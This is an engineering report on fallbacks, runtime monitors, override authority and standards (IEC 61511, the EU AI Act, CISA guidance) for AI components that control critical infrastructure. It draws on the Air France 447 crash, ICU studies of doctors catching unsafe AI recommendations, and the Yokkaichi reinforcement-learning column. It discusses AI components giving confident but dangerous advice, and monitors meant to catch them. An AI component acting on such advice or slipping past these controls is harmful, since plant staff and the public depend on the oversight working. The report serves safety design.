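Each speed display was wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines and control surfaces worked normally throughout. Neither copilot called for the official procedure for unreliable airspeed, which used pitch (the angle of the aircraft's nose) and thrust. Pilots can set both without knowing the speed. The procedure is the kind of holding action that the time budget requires, because it works before anyone knows which sensor has failed.

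The BEA found several reasons why the handover was difficult. The autopilot's disconnection surprised the pilots. None of the failure messages on their screens clearly indicated that the measured speeds disagreed. The crossbars that guide a pilot's inputs disappeared and reappeared several times, in changing modes. The aircraft had also switched to flight-control rules that gave weaker protection against a stall than before.

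The stall warning was misleading because it stopped when it had no valid angle-of-attack readings, and the computers were designed to reject those readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he apparently reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A runtime monitor for an AI component could cause the same confusion if it gave no signal whenever its inputs were missing. The monitor needs a signal for "no valid data" that is clearly different from "no problem".

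The three pilots had more than 20,000 flying hours between them. But the copilots had no in-flight training at high altitude in the unreliable-airspeed procedure or in flying by hand, which is close to what Bainbridge had predicted 26 years earlier. Calling the more experienced captain to the cockpit didn't help either, because the aircraft had already stalled by the time he arrived.

The courts have disagreed about who was responsible. In 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter because, although they had made mistakes, nobody had proved that these caused the crash. An appeal court reversed this in May 2026, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. The presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Both companies said they would appeal, according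 to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), so the ruling may be overturned. As engineering, the judge's reasoning is right, because when a design relies on a person to recover from a known failure, that person's training and displays are part of the design.

### Doctors and unsafe AI advice

The pilots at least knew that the autopilot had disconnected. When an AI component gives confident but dangerous advice, the person may get no sign that anything is wrong.

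In *Eye Tracking Insights into Physician Behaviour with Safe and Unsafe Explainable AI Recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. Each doctor made a prescribing decision, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with explanations, and decided again. The doctors looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones. But they did not look noticeably more at any of the four kinds of explanation when the advice was unsafe, though helping doctors spot bad advice is one of the main reasons for providing explanations.

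*Safety of Human-AI Cooperative Decision-Making Within Intensive Care* (2025) describes a simulation in which doctors treated a mannequin for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and set the doses of two drugs with advice from an AI. The doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

That is a good result for human oversight, but not a complete safeguard. If an AI component made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were unsafe, doctors at these rates would reject 46 of the unsafe ones and follow four. They would also reject about 276 safe ones. Many of those rejections would do no harm, since the doctor's own dose may be equally good, but the hospital would lose much of whatever benefit the AI component offers.

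The simulation probably overstates how well doctors would work as a fallback. They had examined the case and chosen a dose before they saw the AI's, so they already understood the situation, which Bainbridge says takes time. If an automatic pump called a doctor to the bedside at 3 a.m., the doctor wouldn't yet have that understanding.

Doctors did worse in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports that those with access to error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on six written cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show what caused the different results. Still, when there is time, it seems wise to ask people for their own judgement before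 showing them the AI component's.

There is much less evidence of this kind from control rooms. None of the grid tests described earlier examined how working operators respond to a dangerous recommendation. An operator who supervises hundreds of measurements can't examine each one the way a doctor examines a patient, so the 92% figure shouldn't be applied to control rooms.

### The case for a human fallback

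Accident reports are a biased sample of handovers, because a handover that goes well rarely produces one. Before Air France 447, other crews had survived the same handover after losing their airspeed readings to ice. The BEA reported that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control because those flights had not strayed significantly from their paths. But many of those crews had failed to apply the procedure, and nobody treated that as a warning. An owner who looks only at the outcomes of past handovers can make the same mistake with an AI component. Owners should also check whether operators did what the design assumes they will do.

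The best argument for a human fallback is that people can use information the automation doesn't have. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false angle-of-attack readings. The flight computers, which ran conventional software, not AI, acted on these readings and twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The pilots could see and feel that the computers' response made no sense. They levelled the aircraft each time, flew it by hand and landed safely at Learmonth. An automatic backup that relied on the same readings might have made the same error.

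A verified backup controller also covers only the faults its designers thought of. Bainbridge points out that operating procedures have the same limit, and that plants keep operators partly to fill the gaps. She considers people impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. This suggests that an automatic fallback should keep the plant safe for the next half hour, so that a person has time to work out what to do after that, rather than having to do both jobs within the first minute.

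### Warnings, reasons and practice

An earlier warning gives the operator more time to respond. If the AI component in the tank example called the operator a minute sooner, the operator would have half a minute to spare instead of being half a minute late. But an earlier warning has to rely on weaker evidence, so it will produce more needless calls. Some failures, such as iced probes, also show hardly any signs in advance.

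The AI component could help by telling the operator, without asking for any action, that conditions are becoming unusual and a handover is possible. The operator could then start working out what state the plant is in. People can prepare each other in the same way. The captain of Air France 447 went to rest without leaving specific instructions for crossing the storm zone ahead. A short discussion of what the copilots would do if the instruments failed might have made the failure less surprising.

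Showing the reason for the uncertainty looks less promising after the eye-tracking results, but those explanations were meant to justify a recommendation. A takeover message is meant to give the operator the fault and the next step. "Speed sensors disagree: hold pitch and thrust" would have given the pilots both in a few words. Long explanations of a model's reasoning are better suited to the investigation afterwards. A useful experiment would compare the two kinds of message under time pressure.

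Regular manual operation is the most direct remedy for fading skill. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that isn't practical. The loss in energy savings can be small. If operators ran a cooling plant by hand for 15 minutes of each eight-hour shift, the AI component would be off about 3% of the time. If it normally saved 9% of the energy, as at one of BCOOLER's sites, the savings would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, provided that the operators did as well as the conventional program. Practising on a real drug pump or unstable process could be dangerous, so a simulator is the better choice there.

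Practice has to resemble the emergency, so fifteen quiet minutes a day won't prepare operators for a sensor failure during a surge. The Air France copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the season before the accident, but the BEA thought the type of scenario made it hard for crews to connect the procedure with what they met in flight. Simulators also can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies and giving them practice in solving unfamiliar problems.

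Some operators practice manual control without permission. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was present. She links this to the importance of skill, since people who know they can take over find the job less stressful and more rewarding.

### Who may override

A person who sees the problem and knows what to do still needs the authority to act. On Air France 447, the copilot who wasn't flying said he was taking the controls. His colleague took them back almost immediately without saying so, and two minutes later both were moving their sidesticks at the same time. The captain had not explicitly told them which one was in charge. Any plant with several operators, or with an operator on site and another at a remote centre, needs one person in command at a time and a spoken or displayed confirmation whenever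 command passes to someone else.

Outsiders may also have good reasons to override a controller. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes three levels of authority to override the automation that runs a city's buildings, power and traffic. A duty engineer can pause an algorithm for up to four hours if danger is immediate. A municipal controller can pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross agreed thresholds. A civic board that includes community representatives can suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm is serious or persistent.

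Each override switches the system to a fallback that engineers have tested in advance, so people can't improvise a dangerous one. If the overrides had no time limits, a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone noticing. In one simulated case, a community centre's heating system turned the temperature down at 8 p.m. although older visitors stayed until 10. Staff who knew this could override the controller, which didn't have that information. The override spared the visitors two cold hours and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours.

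In a simulated power shortage, the original controller cut off customers with medical or accessibility needs 5.61 times as much as other customers, relative to their demand. The override lowered this ratio to 0.69 without changing the total amount of power cut. Other customers then lost about 1.45 times as much relative to demand, which would exceed Mushkani's default limit of 1.2 if the limit applied in both directions. Favouring people who depend on medical equipment is a reasonable choice, but someone should make it openly. All these results come from simulations with synthetic data, and no operator had to decide under pressure whether to use an override.

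Different rules should govern who can stop an AI component and who can restart it. An operator who suspects immediate danger should be able to switch to a tested fallback without asking anyone, and without fear of blame if the alarm turns out to be false. Milford Haven shows how strong the pressure to keep a unit running can be. A restart can usually wait until someone has found out why the operator stopped the component. Under a simple version of this rule, only Trane could turn BCOOLER back on after a manual stop.

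## How a fallback is specified and tested

A complete specification of a fallback states what triggers it, how quickly the plant must detect the trigger, what the plant then does, how long the resulting state stays safe, whom the system alerts, and what must happen before the AI component gets control back. Each entry must be detailed enough to test, unlike "revert to safe operation if confidence is low".

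### A specification for one valve

Take the inlet valve of the tank in the earlier examples. The tank overflows at 10 m, the inlet can raise the level by 0.02 m/s, the backup needs 70 seconds to stop the rise, and the level sensor may be wrong by 0.2 m. Suppose also that customers can draw the level down by at most 0.001 m/s, and that a level below 0.8 m damages the pumps that the tank feeds. An AI component sets the valve. A specification to prevent overflow might read:

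| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The level reading reaches 8.2 m, or valid readings stop arriving |
| Maximum detection time | 10 seconds |
| Action | A conventional controller closes the inlet valve and ignores the AI component's commands |
| How long the state stays safe | 2 hours from a reading of 8.2 m, 75 minutes from 5.5 m |
| Whom the system alerts | The control-room operator immediately, and the duty engineer if the operator has not responded within 15 minutes |
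| Return to AI control | Two separate level sensors have agreed to within 0.4 m, and both have read below 7.5 m, for 15 minutes. The operator has recorded the cause and switches the AI component back on by hand |

The earlier switch level of 8.4 m was calculated as if the monitor detected the problem immediately. Ten seconds of detection time lets the water rise another 0.2 m, so the switch level has to be 8.2 m. If the specification left out the detection time, a programmer might reasonably average the readings over a minute to remove noise. The water could then rise 1.2 m before the monitor reacted, and the tank could overflow.

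The safe time is limited because customers keep drawing water after the valve closes. A reading of 8.2 m means the tank holds at least 8.0 m. That is 7.2 m above the pumps' limit, enough for two hours at the highest demand. If the sensor fails when the tank is lower, there is less time. If the duty engineer needs an hour to reach the valve after the 15 minutes allowed for the operator, customers could use 4.5 m of water in those 75 minutes. Adding the pumps' 0.8 m limit and the sensor's 0.2 m error gives 5.5 m, so the AI component shouldn't let the reading fall below that in normal operation. A designer who looked only at the AI component would miss this limit, because it depends on the engineer's travel time.

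The table covers overflow only. Running empty needs its own specification, since closing the inlet would make that problem worse.

### Keeping protection apart from control

The valve closure in the table is part of the plant's ordinary control system, which can itself fail. The International Electrotechnical Commission addresses this in two standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a hazard, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both separate the system that runs the plant from a protective system that acts only when the plant approaches a dangerous condition. The protective system normally has its own sensor, logic and valve, so a fault in ordinary control can't disable it. In the tank, a float switch at 9.5 m could close a second inlet valve through separate wiring that bypasses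 the control computer.

The standards define four safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the average probability of failing when needed must be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1, 1 in 100 at SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 at SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Engineers choose the level by working back from the accident rate the owner will tolerate.

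Suppose the AI component would cause an overflow five times a year if nothing intervened. IEC 61511 lets the owner assume that a safeguard in the ordinary control system reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most, so the float switch may have to act 0.5 times a year. If the owner tolerates one overflow in 1,000 years, the float switch and its valve may fail at most 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of the times they are needed, or 1 in 500, which falls within SIL 2.

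Under IEC 61511, the owner also can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless engineers built it to the safety standard. The same limit applies to an AI component that has run for years without trouble, so its record can't justify removing the float switch.

This arithmetic works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the float switch were replaced by a second alarm on the same level sensor. If that sensor stuck unnoticed once in 20 years while the tank was filling, the tank could overflow once in 20 years, whatever the other figures were.

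A protective system can also fail long before anyone needs it. For a simple device that breaks at a rate *λ* and gets a full test at intervals of *T*, the average probability of failing when needed is roughly *λT*/2. If a float switch breaks unnoticed once in 50 years and is tested yearly, that probability is 0.02 × 1/2, or 1 in 100, which misses the owner's target of 1 in 500. Testing the switch every two months would lower it to about 1 in 600. The fallback from AI control can also break unnoticed, so owners should test it on a schedule.

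### AI inside a safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. The tank with its float switch is an example of the second use. If a neural network with a camera replaced the float switch, the AI would be inside the safety function. The owner would then have to show that the network fails no more than once in 500 demands, including at night and with condensation on the lens.

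TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes a second part with guidance on the same three uses and general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The remaining part gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed voting on its committee draft, an intermediate stage, on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, the safest course for a plant owner is to keep the AI outside the safety function, since IEC 61511 already sets out how to protect the plant in that arrangement.

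### How nuclear regulators would contain AI failures

In a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that testing alone can't provide significant assurance. Confidence may therefore have to come from the design around the component. They suggest keeping unknown failures from causing harm by using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, such as conventional systems that limit its inputs and outputs. The paper says it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

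The regulators sort AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. The most difficult uses are those where a failure would be serious and a person has too little time to check the output. In these cases, either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to limit the damage. The regulators warn that a use may be very hard to justify if conventional technology can't limit the damage.

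An AI component with no safety role can still weaken protection. Suppose it analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. An AI controller that triggers needless fallbacks can have the same effect if the fallback relies on safety equipment.

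Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK regulator, sets out three arguments an owner could make: that the plant can tolerate any failure of the AI, that other equipment or people can prevent the failure from causing harm, or that the AI prevents greater risks than it creates. Limiting the AI's outputs to a safe range supports the first argument, but Adelard notes that a random number generator would also be safe within that range, so the owner still has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment.

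A specification could take its fallback triggers from Adelard's three monitors. An environment monitor checks whether conditions are within the AI's design range, a health monitor checks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI, and a behaviour monitor checks its outputs against fixed limits. Each monitor needs a recovery strategy. Adelard expects most of these to be handovers to a person, because a conventional system that could do the AI's job would already be doing it. This reasoning underrates simple backups, which only need to keep the plant safe and don't have to match the AI's performance. BCOOLER's rule-based backup used more energy than the AI but ran the cooling plants well.

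Regulators have since concluded that they can mostly work with their existing rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry* (the US agency uses "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI) describes an October 2024 review that found the agency's regulations and more than 500 guides generally sufficient, though some areas may need clarification. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR publishes findings of regulatory sandboxing to develop AI capability* (2026) similarly calls the UK framework well suited to AI. That project studied software that interprets images, not software that controls a process, and its findings are not a formal regulatory position.

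Practical advice on deployment is more cautious. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommends a hazard analysis for each way of deploying an AI system. It also advises owners to assume that existing training data are no longer adequate when the system moves to a new operation. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) starts with systems that pose minimal safety risk.

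### How many trials are enough

Trials are more useful for the fallback than for the AI component, because the fallback is simpler and engineers can list most of the situations in which the plant will need it. Suppose it fails with probability *p* each time. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fallback has probability *p* of failing each independent test, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives approximately 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Passing that many tests without a failure rules out a failure probability of *p* or higher with 95% confidence.

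| Failure probability to support, at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials | Time needed if the plant uses the fallback once a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 2.5 years |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 years |

These probabilities match the limits for SIL 1, 2 and 3, but passing the trials isn't enough to earn a SIL, because the standards also cover the hardware and how engineers developed the system. The last column shows why it is impractical to test a fallback by waiting for real emergencies.

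To have a good chance of passing a test of 300 trials without a failure, a fallback has to be much more reliable than its claimed failure limit requires. One that fails once in 200 demands meets a limit of 1 in 100 but has only a 22% chance of passing. One that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 74% chance.

If a trial fails, the engineers can either fix the cause and restart the count, or extend the test to about 474 trials in total, which is enough to support the same claim if no other trial fails. They can't ignore the failure and run another 300 trials.

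The trials also have to be independent and representative. Freezing the same sensor at the same water level 300 times provides little more evidence than doing it once. The testers should vary the level, the inflow, and the type and timing of the fault. They need to count each type of fault separately, because 299 successes with a missing reading are little evidence that the fallback can handle a frozen one.

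### How many alarms are false

A fallback can also fail by triggering too often. If the AI component makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, a monitor that wrongly rejects 0.5% of safe decisions causes about 1.4 needless fallbacks a day. If each takes 45 minutes to clear, the AI component is off for about an hour a day.

Now suppose that a dangerous decision occurs once in 10,000, or about every five weeks, and that the monitor catches 95% of them. In 10,000 decisions it raises 0.95 correct alarms on average and about 50 false ones:

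0.95 / (0.95 + 50) = 1.9%.

Fewer than one alarm in 50 is real, so after dozens of false alarms in a row, an operator may well dismiss the real one. This can happen even though 1.4 alarms a day is far below the industry target of one every 10 minutes and doesn't overload the operator.

The monitor could wait for two suspicious decisions in a row before raising an alarm. If its errors are independent, false alarms fall to one in 40,000 decisions, or about one every 139 days. It still catches 90% of dangers that last long enough, and 78% of its alarms are then real. A drifting sensor would produce false alarms in succession, so the actual improvement would probably be smaller. Waiting also adds a five-minute delay, during which the water in the tank could rise by up to 6 m. For the tank, it is better to close the valve on the first suspicious decision, and to call the operator only if the next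 one is also suspicious or the valve stays closed for more than a few minutes.

### From simulation to live control

Engineers usually test a controller in stages, each of which replaces more of the model with the real plant. For the tank, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the testers do | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the AI component, monitor and backup on a model of the tank | The switch level is too high for the fastest inflow |
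| Fault injection | Deliberately freeze the sensor, delay readings or crash the software | The monitor accepts a frozen reading as valid |
| Hardware in the loop | Connect the real control equipment to the simulated tank | The equipment takes 15 seconds to detect a lost signal, not 10 |
| Shadow running | Feed live data to the AI component but don't use its commands | The trigger fires several times a day in harmless conditions |
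| Limited live control | Let the AI component move the real valve within a narrow range, with staff present | The valve wears out because the AI component moves it constantly |

Fault injection is the practical way to get hundreds of trials. Running 3,000 simulated trials at one minute each takes 50 hours, and running 300 on real equipment at five minutes each takes 25 hours. But simulated trials support claims only about the simulated tank, so the engineers should repeat a sample of them on the equipment, and some on the live plant while the tank level is near the middle of its range.

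Shadow running measures false alarms well but missed dangers badly. In 30 days, the AI component makes 8,640 decisions. At the rates above, the testers would see about 43 false alarms, enough for a fair estimate, but probably at most one dangerous decision. The plant also does not carry out the AI component's commands, so it never enters the states they would have led to.

The National Academies recommend that a team separate from the developers collect its own test data for machine-learning components. They also suggest that several teams write requirements independently, since close agreement is a sign that the requirements are valid. To check whether a component relies on accidental correlations, testers can change inputs that shouldn't matter. For example, if changing the date in the data makes the tank's AI component open the valve further, the component has wrongly learned to use the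 date.

Engineers can't fully test a novelty check before deployment. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training tends to discount rare events. They want systems in changing environments to detect new conditions during operation, collect data on them and retrain. But retraining produces a new component, and engineers have to repeat many of the tests because, Adelard warns, a change to the data or model can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change.

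### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, provides a rare public example of staged testing that led to years of direct control. Nearly everything published about it comes from its owner, ENEOS Materials, or from Yokogawa, which supplied the AI component. The performance figures below are the companies' own and come without an independent evaluation.

The AI component controls a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and conventional controllers had not achieved both. Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* says operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. ENEOS chose this column because it didn't want to replace conventional control where that already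 worked well.

The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to JSR. According to Yokogawa (2022), the AI component learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. The engineers then ran it on past data, to see how it would have acted when problems occurred, and on live data, while experienced operators judged its instructions. Control Global reports that for six months operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and manually entered the ones they accepted. Unlike shadow running, this stage showed how the column responded to the AI component's choices, while a person could still reject each one.

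Starting on 17 January 2022, the AI component directly controlled the valves for 35 days. The ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the AI's actions, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, remained active. Operators could also switch the AI off and return to the conventional control system.

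The operators were less certain about when to use the fallback. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI component, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't considered. They were sensible to ask, but a specification should settle in advance when operators can stop the AI.

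The companies report that nobody had to take over during the 35 days and that all the product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after almost a year of tests, and that the system used 40% less steam than manual control. The steam figure comes from a comparison with earlier operation, so it is weaker evidence than BCOOLER's alternating days. By 2026, ENEOS said that the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

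By the rule of three, 840 hours without a takeover are compatible with a true rate of one every 280 hours, or about 31 a year. Four years of continuous operation without one would lower that to one every 16 months. The two periods can't simply be added together, because according to Yokogawa's case study, a new version of the model started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, so the first 840 hours tested a different version. However, Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different events.

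A long run without a takeover also provides no evidence about the fallback, because nobody used it. The companies say they planned how to respond if the AI component malfunctions, but they don't report testing those plans. Returning to the conventional system requires the operators to control the two valves manually again, and their skill may have faded after four years. Regular shifts under manual control would show whether it has.

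## What official guidance and law require

Official texts on AI offer limited help to an owner filling in a specification like the one for the tank's inlet valve. The most detailed guidance is voluntary, the US standards agency has only announced its plans for a critical-infrastructure profile, and the EU's binding rules for these systems don't apply until December 2027. All of these texts favour having a fallback, but none gives a numerical threshold for using it or defines a safe state in general terms.

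### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC) and their partner agencies wrote their guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Four of its recommendations deal directly with fallbacks:

- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems.
- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decisions.
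- Plan how to bypass or replace the AI component, and add this to the plant's existing safety and incident-response procedures.
- Make the AI component fail without disrupting critical operations.

The fallback can be conventional automation or manual control. But some control equipment now comes with AI built in, and operators can't bypass it if only the supplier can switch it off. CISA therefore wants contracts to let operators disable AI features, and tells owners to ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. Suppliers should also warn customers if they discover that the AI may give bad advice or take a wrong action.

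The guidance is firmest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. It also tells owners to check first whether an established technology meets their needs, as ENEOS did at Yokkaichi.

The document states that it imposes no requirements and does not override existing law, so an owner who never sets a threshold does not violate it.

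### The missing numbers

CISA's one example of when to revert to a non-AI system is when the AI's outputs "fall below performance and safety thresholds". This is circular, because the owner still has to decide what those thresholds are.

The document's only numerical targets come from a fictional project to predict generator failures. The project must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and its data collection may use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. But false alarms only have to be "rare". An owner might consider 1.4 false alarms a day rare, though in the earlier example fewer than one alarm in 50 was real at that rate. The guidance correctly tells owners to compare false positives with the base rate of real events, but gives no example of the calculation.

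The guidance also leaves owners to define their own safe states, because these differ by sector. That is reasonable, but the guidance could still have recommended that every owner state how long the plant can stay in its safe state.

CISA's advice to avoid disrupting critical operations suits a cooling circuit or a power grid, but at a refinery like the one at Milford Haven, safety may require disrupting them. A manager under pressure to keep producing could take the advice to mean that a plant should never stop. CISA presumably doesn't intend this, since it wants owners to include AI failures in their safety procedures.

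### Human approval and fast processes

If a controller makes 288 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one, the reviews take 9.6 hours, more than a full shift. The grid controller that proposed new generator settings ten times a second would leave no time for review.

CISA partly acknowledges the problem of delay when it warns that AI may be too slow for some processes. But it also cites delays, along with safety, as a reason to keep a person in the loop, even though a person is usually slower than the AI. For AI that changes control logic, CISA suggests that safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state should trigger human intervention. This is more practical than having a person approve every change, but CISA doesn't explain what the plant should do while it waits for the person.

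Under the guidance, owners should "limit" an AI model's power to take potentially dangerous actions without human oversight, which leaves room for an automatic monitor where a person would be too slow. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described a stricter rule, reporting that the guidance calls for protocols under which a model can never take such actions without human oversight.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that some of the more than 400 participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that failures of AI agents may develop faster than people can respond. NIST plans new guidance on such incidents.

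Owners can reconcile the two demands by having people approve the limits on the AI component's actions, any change to the control logic, and the return to AI control after a fallback. A runtime monitor then checks individual actions.

### NIST's planned profile

On 7 April 2026, NIST published a short concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies NIST's general framework for managing AI risks to a particular field, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says this one will cover sectors including energy, water and transport. The framework is voluntary, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* says the agency is revising it.

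The note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the needs that the profile will address. Its examples of trustworthy systems include optimisers that degrade gracefully in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors, vehicles with deterministic fail-safe controllers, and plant monitors that watch for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified them. It also includes software that keeps data centres running in an emergency without overloading the local utilities. Covering such software would usefully add to the guidance for individual plants, given what happened when data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time.

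Graceful degradation and fail-safe operation can require opposite actions. For example, graceful degradation keeps a pump running at a cautious speed, but fail-safe operation may stop it. The note doesn't explain how to choose between them, but one of its aims, harmonising definitions across sectors, would be a good first step.

NIST appears not to have published a draft of the profile as of early December 2026. NIST's *Concept Note*, the project's web page, invites people to join a discussion group and mailing list but gives no deadline. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview page updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the concept note. An owner designing a fallback now shouldn't wait for the profile.

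### Which infrastructure the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law, and most of its detailed requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Whether the Act covers a controller therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. In the 2024 text, Article 3 includes any component that fulfils a safety function, and any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are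 systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

Article 3 and the recital can give different answers for an AI component that runs the plant. If a grid controller fails, people may be in danger, so Article 3 seems to cover it. But the grid can't work without a controller, so the controller doesn't fit the recital's description. Under EU law, a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. A cautious owner would therefore treat a controller as high-risk if its failure could hurt someone. Owners should also check the definition in the amended Act, since the EU changed parts of the law in 2026.

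Annex III leaves out chemical plants and refineries. If the distillation column at Yokkaichi were in Europe, its AI component would fall outside the infrastructure category. The Act could still cover it as a safety component of a regulated product such as pressure equipment.

### Stop buttons, backups and thresholds

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard or override its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

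The Act doesn't define that state. The wording also refers to halting the AI system, which is different from making the plant safe.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require every system to have a backup.

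Article 26 of the EU AI Act still makes a fallback hard to avoid in practice. It requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers health or safety. A water company can do this without cutting off the town's water only if the plant can run without the AI. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The crash of Air France 447, whose crew lost control of the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected, shows why this requirement is sensible.

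Article 9 comes closest to requiring a threshold. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the intended purpose, and must define these in advance so that they can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But providers still set the thresholds themselves, and a pass mark in testing is different from the trigger that makes a running plant switch to its backup.

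The provider has to design the stop function, but which states are safe depends on the deployer's pipes, tanks and staff. A company that sells the same controller to 50 plants can't choose one safe state for all of them, so each contract should specify which signal the AI component sends when it stops, how quickly it sends that signal, and which equipment at the plant responds.

### The dates and the missing standards

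The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Use of AI | Part of the Act | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
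| Medical devices and safety components of other regulated products, such as lifts | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A learned controller for a water supply would therefore come under these rules eight months before one in an insulin pump. The pump must also satisfy European medical-device law, as pumps in the United States come under the FDA. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* notes that machinery is treated differently, so a manufacturer of industrial equipment should check which rules apply.

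According to Legal 500, the Act applies to systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The 2024 text made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 even if their design didn't change. That could affect publicly owned water companies. The general rule gives other owners an incentive to install a controller before December 2027 and then avoid changing it. It may also lead to disputes about whether retraining counts as a significant design change. BCOOLER's daily retraining probably wouldn't, but replacing its networks with a language model probably would.

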